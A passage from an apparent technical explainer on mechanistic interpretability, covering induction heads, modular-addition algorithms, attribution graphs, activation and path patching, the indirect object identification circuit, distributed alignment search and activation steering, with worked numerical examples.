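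Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of models with 24 or 40 layers. They also argued that these heads may account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. In models of every size with more than one layer, the heads formed during the same short period of training in which this ability improved sharply. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced it. For large models the evidence was only correlational, so some other change in the same period could have caused the improvement.

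A high score on random tokens also doesn't show what a head does in ordinary text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 Small that picks the right name to complete a sentence. Two heads in this circuit are among the five with the highest induction scores in the model. But heads with other roles in the circuit also affect the next token's logit on repeated random sequences, so copying alone is a poor test of what a head does. The name "induction head" can also mislead. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "symbolic induction heads", which help continue abstract patterns such as ABA and are largely different from the heads that pass the standard test.

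### Repeats in speech and proteins

The standard test also works on other kinds of data. SpiritLM processes both speech and text. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's prefix-matching heads have a similar distribution for random text, random speech and a mixture of the two, although the scores vary in strength.

Proteins, a harder case, are chains of amino acids in which segments often repeat, sometimes with mutations. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, two models that predict a hidden amino acid from those on both sides of it. When the researchers hid one amino acid in one of two copies of a segment, both models predicted it correctly at least 99 per cent of the time for exact repeats and about 79 per cent of the time for repeats with substitutions.

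In early layers, some heads attend to positions at a fixed distance from the hidden one, and some neurons respond to groups of biochemically similar amino acids. In middle layers, induction heads attend to the corresponding position in the other copy and copy its amino acid. Neurons in the last layers then refine the prediction. This mechanism differs slightly from the one in language models because the token at the current position is hidden. The model can't match that token, so it presumably has to rely on the token's neighbours.

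Pomerants and colleagues sorted the 149 heads that were consistently important in ESM-3 into three clusters: 99 heads attended at fixed distances, 43 favoured particular amino acids, and seven were induction heads. The clusters are limited confirmation of these patterns, because the researchers had already identified all three by eye and included an induction score in the clustering measures. A comparison of circuits is more convincing. The circuit for repeats with substitutions also worked on exact repeats, but the circuits for exact repeats didn't fully work on repeats with substitutions, so the models seem to build on one shared mechanism.

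ESM-3 and ESM-C share this mechanism, except that ESM-3 also uses neurons sensitive to a protein's local folded shape. Pomerants and colleagues link this difference to ESM-3's training on structural data.

### The same task, learned in different ways

Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends heavily on the level of detail, as small networks that learn modular addition show. Modular addition works like arithmetic on a clock face, so with 12 hours, 7 + 8 = 3. The networks represent each number as a point on a circle, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms they can then use to compute the sum.

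The Clock algorithm multiplies coordinates in a way that adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and uses the direction of the midpoint. The midpoint of 3 and 4 lies in the direction of half past three, and doubling that angle gives 7. In the notation of *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the scores for a possible answer c are

Clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

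Here k is the angle for one step, which is 30 degrees on a clock face. For 3 and 4, the extra factor in the Pizza score is 0.97 and makes little difference. For 1 and 7, it is zero because the points are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the network can't distinguish their sum, 10, from the sum of 1 and 7, which is 8, on this circle. It therefore uses several circles with different values of k, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

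Two networks can give the same answers using different algorithms. Even with the same algorithm, they can learn different values of k because their random starting weights differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless argues that Clock and Pizza networks share a single, more abstract procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups leave one candidate. The Chinese remainder theorem works the same way. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it must be 11.

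So universality is easier to defend for abstract descriptions than for details. But we can also predict less from the abstract description. It doesn't imply that a Pizza network will give weak scores to 1 and 7, and somebody who wanted to repair or edit the network would need to know that.

### Following a feature through the layers

Sparse autoencoders at different layers number their latents independently, so latent 500 at one layer has nothing to do with latent 500 at the next. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, pair latents by their directions, which requires no text at all. Their method looks for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total of

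‖d(i) − d′(match(i))‖²

where d(i) is the direction of latent i at one layer and d′(match(i)) is the direction of its partner at the other. Vectors in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, and so do the latents' activation thresholds. The researchers therefore multiply each decoder direction by its latent's threshold before comparing. This doesn't alter the autoencoder's output, but it improved the matches.

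A one-to-one pairing gives every latent a partner, even if its feature has no counterpart at the next layer. It can also separate the closest pair, because it maximizes total similarity. Suppose one layer has latents with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next has (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The closest match for (1, 0) is (0.8, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.8. Pairing them leaves the other two with a similarity of −0.8, for a total of zero. Swapping partners gives two pairs with a similarity of 0.6, for a total of 1.2, so the method selects the swap. Ghosh and colleagues add that pairings based on encoder directions and on decoder directions can largely agree even when few of the pairs are closely aligned. Researchers therefore also need to set a minimum similarity for accepting a pair.

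A language model compared the labels of paired latents in Gemma 2 and found almost no pairs with the same meaning in the early layers. The number of matching pairs started to rise after the tenth layer. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the lack of early matches mainly to the autoencoders, which differ widely in how many latents they activate in the early layers, so the result doesn't show that features fail to persist there.

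Another approach is to measure how often two latents are active on the same tokens. This worked somewhat better in the early layers, but it can't distinguish one feature that persists from two features that tend to occur together. Crosscoders avoid the need to pair latents across layers, since each of their latents spans several layers.

| Method | Counts as the same feature | Can confuse |
|---|---|---|
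| Similar directions | Latents whose directions nearly coincide | A feature whose direction has changed with one that has disappeared |
| Co-activation | Latents active on the same tokens | One lasting feature with two that occur together |
| Crosscoder | One latent with a direction at several layers | A feature that simply persists with one that the network keeps recomputing |

A cross-layer transcoder has a similar problem. It reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compared it with ordinary transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The ordinary transcoders gave a chain of Copenhagen latents of length seven, which the cross-layer version merged into latents at layer 1. Merging them made the result much easier to read, but it hid a loop in which Copenhagen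 and Denmark latents kept reinforcing each other.

### How to build an attribution graph

Matching shows that a feature continues, but not what it does to other features. An attribution graph shows this for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. **Replace the MLP blocks.** Transcoder latents take the place of every block's neurons. In an 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.
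2. **Correct the errors.** For the prompt under study, the software adds back the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's version. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes. The software also freezes the attention weights and scaling factors at their recorded values. The new model then reproduces the original output exactly on this prompt.
3. **Compute the edges.** The edge from one latent to a later one is the first latent's activation times a fixed weight, which adds up all the direct routes between them, including routes through the frozen attention heads. Every such effect is linear, so the edges into a latent add up to its input.
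4. **Prune.** The software removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. **Group the latents.** Researchers combine latents that have the same role on this prompt into supernodes.

Pruning also has to count indirect influence. Suppose the output receives 3 from latent P and 1 from latent Q. P receives equal amounts from an input word and an error node, and Q receives everything from the word. P has a 75 per cent share of the output and Q has 25 per cent. The word's share is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1, or 62.5 per cent, and the error node has the remaining 37.5 per cent. For a whole graph, the software puts the direct shares into a matrix A and computes A + A² + A³ + …, where each term covers paths one step longer than the term before.

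The amount of pruning greatly changes what a reader sees. One graph had 236 nodes with light pruning, 55 with the default and 27 with heavy pruning. Its completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 to 0.58. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) made the method available as an open-source library for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

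Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling in a request to Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse. Graphs also normally omit latents that are inactive because something suppressed them.

The frozen attention weights cause a different problem. On the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally", but doesn't show that the head attended there because "Aunt" came before. The standard graph therefore leaves out the crucial step of the best-established motif in transformers. In July 2025, according to its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic published a method that explains attention weights by interactions between features and adds this information to the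 graphs.

### Searching many graphs

One graph covers one prompt, so it can't show that a pattern recurs. Researchers can instead examine the fixed weights between latents, which are the same for every prompt, but many large weights connect latents that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying each weight by

(average of a(s) · a(t)) / (average of a(t))

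where a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the earlier and the later latent. More of the strongest connections then made sense. The correction hides inhibition, however, because a latent that always silences another is never active at the same time. On two-digit addition, where they could restrict the search to relevant latents, they found an arrangement that recurred. Latents for pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, feed latents for sums ending in 5.

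The other option is to compare many graphs, but annotating one by hand can take one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini instead. It described each latent in a graph of Gemma 2 2B from five example passages and the tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the 50 most influential latents into named groups, added the rest in batches, and finally merged or dropped groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph cost about five cents, so annotating 1,000 would cost around 50 dollars.

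The results were compared with human annotations of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model was given a description of a group and had to identify which of ten latents belonged to it. In the other, it had to identify which five of ten passages activated a latent in the group.

| Grouping | Correct latent | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential latents | 80.8% | 81.7% |
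| GPT-5 mini, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The second row is the fairest comparison with people, because the groups are of similar size. GPT-5 mini also had an advantage in the first test, because the test uses written descriptions of latents, which the model had already used to form the groups. On real passages it only matched the human annotators. Easier wrong answers probably also raised the 93.4 per cent figure, since they came from latents that GPT-5 mini had already set aside as irrelevant.

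The automated groups included the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. The procedure overlooked it in two of the other three, and in the third the pruned graph had no latent for it. The procedure did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. It ignores the graph's edges and each latent's layer and position, which a human annotator can use.

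Patel and colleagues then annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. They used GPT-5.4's ratings of how interesting each graph was to choose 10 for human review, and found two of these interesting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and latents for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead, since it went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". But "North Fork" is usually the name of a river, so the latents may only have helped to predict "Fork". In the other graph, separate groups for several Academy Award categories were active at once.

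This is a quick way to find graphs worth reading, but it doesn't show how often an arrangement recurs. To measure that, researchers would have to define the arrangement in advance and count how often it appears in all 1,000 graphs, including the 990 that nobody reviewed.

### Groupings chosen by hand

Supernodes make graphs readable, but they also make it easier for researchers to find the pattern they expect. Ameisen and colleagues group latents by whichever property matters for the claim they are making. On a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", they combined three latents for the word "digital" because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. On another prompt, their Michael Jordan group included a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They tried automated clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

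Such groups are hard to do without. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. A "say during" group would therefore have different members on different prompts, and the analyst would have to decide whether it was still the same group.

Labels can also create false patterns. Addition is unusual because researchers can check a latent on every possible sum. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that a latent they thought represented any sum ending in 5 actually represented "6 + 9". The mistake would have made an intermediate step look like the result. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects such as refusal, where no such check exists.

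*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses fixed rules, rather than an analyst's choice, to group latents by how they respond to several related prompts. One latent looked like a detector for "is" on the original prompt. On the other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the rules labelled it as promoting "capital".

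They tested the groups by suppressing those for one item, such as a state, and amplifying those for another, to see whether the answer changed accordingly. As a control, they did the same with random latents from the same layers:

| Questions about | Success with the groups | Success with random latents |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% |
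| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Birardi and Paulo developed the rules on state capitals and applied them unchanged to the other topics. The groups outperformed random latents every time, so they aren't just a product of the researchers' expectations. But a rule that works well on capitals and books can still miss most of what matters for painters.

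## How does intervening test a causal role?

Birardi and Paulo knew that their groups of latents mattered because changing them made the model name a different capital. Without that test, they would have known only that the groups were correlated with the answer. Correlation is weak evidence of a causal role because a network can hold the same information in several places. Suppose one attention head's output rises whenever a model is about to write "Paris". The head may cause the model to write it, or it may be responding to "France" and producing a result that no later layer uses, while a different head supplies the answer. Recordings from a million prompts could look the same in both cases.

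Researchers can test whether an attention head plays a causal role by keeping the prompt fixed, overwriting the head's output during the forward pass, and letting the later layers run as usual. Neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments because researchers can repeat a run exactly and attribute any difference in the output to the change they made. The meaning of that difference depends on what they replaced the original activation with.

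### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, mean ablation with its average over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input. Suppose a head outputs 10 on every prompt, plus 1 if the subject is singular or minus 1 if it is plural. Its activation on a singular prompt is then 11.

| Ablation | New activation | Effect on what the head passes on |
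|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes the information about the subject and the constant 10 |
| Mean | 10 | Removes only the information about the subject |
| Resample, from a plural prompt | 9 | Replaces "singular" with "plural" |

If later components depend on the constant 10, zero ablation could break the model for reasons unrelated to grammar. Mean ablation avoids this, but this head never produces 10. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues for resampling because both zeros and averages can take a network too far from any state it could actually reach. A resampled value has at least occurred on some input. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score a chatbot's answers, suggests zero ablation when no matched pair of inputs is available.

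### Activation patching

Resampling is much more informative when the two inputs differ in only one respect. In activation patching, researchers choose a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour they want to explain, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying an activation between the runs can change which landmark the model is dealing with, but both runs still involve an English sentence about a location.

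The copying can go in either direction. Denoising copies a clean activation into the run on the corrupted prompt, to see whether this restores the original behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the run on the clean prompt, to see whether this breaks the behaviour.

Researchers usually measure the result as a logit difference, here the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the effect of denoising as follows:

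effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching, the effect is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.75, meaning that the patch restored three quarters of the gap between the two prompts. For noising, the effect is (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted), so a patch that lowers the logit difference on the clean prompt from 3 to 2 has an effect of 0.25.

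Probabilities are harder to compare. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only options, a component that added 2 to the logit difference would raise the probability of "Rome" from 50 to 88 per cent when the difference started at 0, but only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent when it started at 4. Logit differences also have a weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda point out. In the example above, the corrupted run favours "Paris", so a patch that damaged the model until it had no preference would raise the difference from −1 to 0 and score 0.25 without restoring anything about Rome. The two logits are therefore worth checking separately.

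Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A component that makes the model answer with the name of a place would do so for both the Colosseum and the Louvre, so patching between those prompts would miss it. To find where the model represents which language the sentence is in, a researcher could patch from an Italian version of the sentence instead.

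Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, so they don't have to write a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a peak effect in the MLP layers two to five times as high as replacing words did. In a task about names, noise made an attention head that normally helps look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms, and they recommend replacing words.

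### Necessary or sufficient?

Noising tests whether an activation is necessary for a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree, as a network with just two inputs to its output shows:

| The output needs | Removing A from the clean run | Restoring A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Changes nothing, because B is still there | Restores everything |
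| A and B | Breaks the behaviour | Changes nothing, because B is still missing |

Transformers contain both arrangements. Two heads that do the same job match the first row, and a head that needs an earlier head's output matches the second. Someone who used only noising could conclude that neither redundant head matters, and with only denoising they could miss both parts of the second arrangement. Removing A and B together would reveal the redundancy, but the number of combinations to test grows very quickly as components are added.

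In a chain of components, restoring the activation of any single one that everything passes through can be sufficient to restore the model's answer, even though the other components are also part of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to restore the answer because that activation already contains the results of the earlier steps, but the early head is still part of the circuit.

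### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component, so it measures the component's total effect. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference directly and also activates head B, which adds another 1. Patching A gives a total effect of 3, but the total could also be 3 if A acted only through B. Path patching distinguishes these cases by measuring one route at a time. The effect along the direct route from A to the output would be 2 in the first case and 0 if A acted only through B.

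The 2022 paper *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced the method to test whether a sender head affects a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and record all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's activation from the new prompt. Hold every other head at its original activation, so that no effect can travel through those heads.
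3. Record what the receiver would have computed from this altered input.
4. Run the original prompt once more, change only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the output.

The receiver can be a head's query, key or value, or the final vector that the model turns into logits. Step 2 recalculates the MLP blocks, so a "direct" path can still pass through them.

### The indirect object identification circuit

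The same paper used path patching to explain how GPT-2 Small, a model with 144 attention heads, predicts the missing name in prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than that of the subject's name, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3 per cent of cases.

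The corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is repeated, so there is no longer a single right answer. For ablations, the researchers replaced each head's activation with its average over these prompts. An average over the original prompts would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the model relies on.

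They started at the output and worked backwards. Path patching from each head to the logits revealed a few heads in the last layers with large effects. They then looked for heads that affected those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
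| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send a similar signal, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
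| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are removed |

Each role needed its own evidence. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers calculated what each one would write if it attended only to a name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Further patching showed what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The researchers built prompts that changed the repeated name, its position or both, and copied the heads' outputs from those prompts into the original run. The resulting logit difference was roughly

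2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a signal that points to the other name. The name variable is 0 for a random name. The signal about where the repeated name first appeared has more than twice the effect of the signal about which name it is. Removing these heads would not have separated the two signals.

The researchers then tested the circuit as a whole against three criteria. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit, with every head outside it ablated.

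**Faithfulness** compares the circuit's score, F(C), with the model's, F(M). The circuit scored about 3.10, or 87 per cent of the model's 3.56. However, a smaller version without the backup and negative name movers scored within 0.1 of the model. Leaving out heads that lower the score can offset leaving out heads that raise it, so a closer match doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

**Completeness** requires that removing any set of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model leaves the two with similar logit differences. If a model had two identical circuits for a task and researchers had found only one, removing all of that circuit's heads would leave nothing of it but barely affect the model. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced small gaps between the circuit and the model. But when the researchers searched head by head for the sets with the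 largest gaps, they found some of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. Parts of the model outside the circuit's 26 heads must be able to do much of the same work.

**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head, the researchers found other heads to remove first. With those heads gone, removing the head itself changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value. This threshold is low, but it rules out heads that contribute nothing.

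The circuit can also be tested on new prompts. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The paper acknowledges that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

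The evidence is strong that most of these heads do roughly what their names suggest, but much weaker that the list is complete. The account also leaves out the MLP blocks. Removing any one block except the first did little harm, but the model failed at the task when the researchers removed all the blocks after the first together.

Researchers still use the task, mostly because so much is known about it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because GPT-2 Small gets some prompts wrong. The model's accuracy there was 79.7 per cent, presumably because "Mary" had to score higher than every other word and not just "John". But the circuit is so well known that an AI agent that "discovers" it may be remembering it, which is a problem when testing automated researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a description of the circuit by GPT-5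 that gets the main groups right, although it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

### Searching thousands of connections

When Zhang and Nanda used ordinary patching on one head at a time and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of this circuit's three name movers, whichever way they corrupted the prompts. Testing connections instead of heads takes a lot of compute, because GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its components and each test needs another forward pass.

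Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, automates the search for circuits but still relies on repeated patching. It starts at the output, patches each incoming connection, and drops those with little effect. It then repeats the process at the components where the remaining connections begin.

Attribution patching replaces these tests with an estimate:

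effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

Researchers can estimate the effect of every patch for a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass through the network. The forward passes record the clean and corrupted activations, and the backward pass calculates the gradient, or the output's sensitivity to tiny changes, for every clean activation. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each connection by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

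The estimate is exact only if the output changes in a straight line between the two activations. Suppose the logit difference equals an activation up to a value of 2 and stays at 2 for higher activations. If the clean activation is 4 and the corrupted one is 0, patching lowers the logit difference by 2. But the curve is flat at 4, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. The method runs the model on a blend of the two prompts' embeddings at each step. If the activation in our example rises evenly over five steps, it takes the values 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4. The estimate is then (0 − 4) · 0.4 = −1.6, much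 closer to the true effect of −2. This requires up to five times as many gradient calculations, but still far fewer passes than testing every connection.

Even when the gradient isn't zero, the plain estimate can be poor. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared it with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the estimates were typically about twice as large as the real effects. On two of three tasks, edge attribution patching still did better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Inaccurate estimates can be good enough for a search because it only has to rank the important connections near the top. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard for comparison.

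Hanna and colleagues therefore judged circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap with known ones. Across six tasks in GPT-2 Small, integrated gradients produced circuits at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution, though scores from real patching sometimes produced even more faithful ones. They also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a known circuit and still be unfaithful, perhaps because a few missing connections are enough to stop the rest from working.

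Later work mostly tries to catch errors in the gradient shortcut. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways it can miss an important component. The first occurs when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, so a tiny change has almost no effect although a full patch would have a large one. The fix is to recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only after that point. The second occurs when large positive and negative effects cancel out, and randomly dropping parts of the gradient can reveal them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) screens every head with the gradient estimate, flags estimates that look unreliable, and corrects them with a term for the curvature of the output. In all these methods, the gradient is best used to choose which components to test with real patches.

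Even gradient searches take a lot of compute when dictionaries have many thousands of latents. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid interventions. They record activations on many inputs and use sparse linear regression to predict each component from a small number of earlier ones. On a benchmark with 16 artificial circuits and the indirect object task, this recovered the known connections about as accurately as edge attribution with integrated gradients, in much less time. They use the order of the layers to determine which way an influence could run. But if a component left out of the regression drives two others, the regression can still connect them, just as the output of an unused head can correlate with "Paris". Yin and colleagues present the result as a map of dependencies rather than a measurement of causal effects,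 so its connections still need testing.

### Swapping a learned direction

Patching a whole head or layer often replaces more than researchers want, and the quantity they are studying may not match any single component. An interchange intervention starts from a hypothesis about the steps of the algorithm the network follows. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, then copy the activations that supposedly hold one intermediate result from the source run into the base run. They check whether the output changes as it would if the same result were swapped in the algorithm.

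Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold a version of the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8:

| Inputs | Neurons | Sum | Answer |
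|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |

According to the algorithm, taking the first input from the source should change the base's answer to "true". If we copy only the first neuron, we get (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54 and the answer stays "false", so it looks as if the network doesn't store the first input separately. But it does, along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34). A swap along a direction of length one is

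h′ = h(base) + (v · h(source) − v · h(base)) · v

The value along v is 0 for the base and 1 for the source. The result is therefore (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34), which equals (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true".

In this example we know the rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it for a real network as follows:

1. Researchers write down the algorithm they think the network follows.
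2. They choose many base and source inputs and use the algorithm to work out the correct output after each swap.
3. They keep the network's weights fixed and use gradient descent to adjust a rotation matrix, so that swapping certain rotated dimensions produces those outputs.
4. They calculate the share of swaps that give the predicted output, called interchange intervention accuracy, preferably on new inputs.

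The full method learns a rotation of the entire space. *RAVEL* (2024) reduces the computation required by learning only the few directions to be swapped. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many dimensions to swap, a number researchers would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that checks whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. They hypothesised that the network first judges each pair and then compares the two judgements. DAS reached an accuracy of up to 100 per cent, while the best result with ordinary neurons was 73 per cent. The DAS scores may be somewhat optimistic because they were calculated on the same swaps used to learn the rotation.

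A second experiment shows why even a perfect score needs a follow-up. A language model had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, and DAS found dimensions that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". Swapping the values of these dimensions between inputs gave the predicted output every time. But the researchers could also split the dimensions almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network might therefore have been storing the two words separately and working out their relation later. The same check on the equality network found no such split, which considerably strengthens the claim about that network.

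DAS can also succeed partly because it searches such a large space. When Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random, untrained weights, accuracy stayed at chance (50 per cent) in small networks but rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A high score in a very large space therefore needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) shows that DAS can even succeed through pathways that a model never uses on ordinary inputs.

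### Editing latents without losing the error

Sparse autoencoders offer directions that researchers don't have to learn for each hypothesis. With D for the decoder directions, and z and z′ for the latent activations before and after an edit, the error-preserving edit introduced earlier is

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Decoding z′ and replacing the original activation h with the result also deletes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. For example, suppose h is (3, 2), the reconstruction is (2, 2), and the logit difference is the sum of the two entries. We want to switch off a latent with direction (0, 1) and activation 2.

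| Edit | Activation | Logit difference | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 5 | – |
| Switch off the latent, keep the error | (3, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| Switch off the latent, drop the error | (2, 0) | 2 | −3 |
| Change no latent, drop the error | (2, 2) | 4 | −1 |

A third of the effect in the third row has nothing to do with the latent. In practice the damage can be large, as it was with the GPT-4 dictionary. The last row is a useful control, but subtracting it isn't reliable, because later layers are non-linear and the two effects won't usually add up this exactly.

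Even when the error is kept, the edited activation may be one the model could not naturally produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend taking replacement values from real inputs, comparing the edit with other edits of the same size, and measuring its effects on unrelated behaviour.

### Steering and the Golden Gate Bridge

Steering adds a direction to the activations in order to push the model's behaviour:

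h′ = h + α · v

Here v might be a latent's decoder direction or a difference of means, and α sets the strength. In the earlier example of polite and rude requests, the direction for politeness was (2, 0). With α = 1, adding it to the rude activation (1, 1) gives (3, 1), whose first number is between the two polite requests' values of 2 and 4. With α = 5, the result is (11, 1), far beyond anything in the data. The model might become extremely polite, but we would learn little about how it handles an ordinary polite request.

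Clamping is a form of steering that holds a latent at a fixed value whatever the input. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to a version with this latent turned up, which mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. The model's later layers can clearly turn the latent's direction into talk about the bridge. But the latent is probably inactive when someone asks an unmodified Claude what it looks like, so the experiment doesn't show what produces the usual answer.

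It also doesn't show that the model needs the latent when someone asks about the bridge. To test this, researchers could take a prompt about the bridge's colour, set the latent to zero while keeping the error, and see whether the score for "orange" falls more than it does after edits of the same size to other latents. They could also replace the latent's activation with its value from a prompt about another bridge. Templeton and colleagues ran such ablations on other prompts, including a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents whose removal mattered most were not reliably the most active ones, so the strongest activations would have been a poor guide to what the model was using.

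Even if switching off the bridge latent had no effect on "orange", the model might still use it. Other latents might carry the same information, as in the case where the output needs A or B. To test this, researchers would have to switch off the bridge latent and the others together.

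## When does an intervention mislead?

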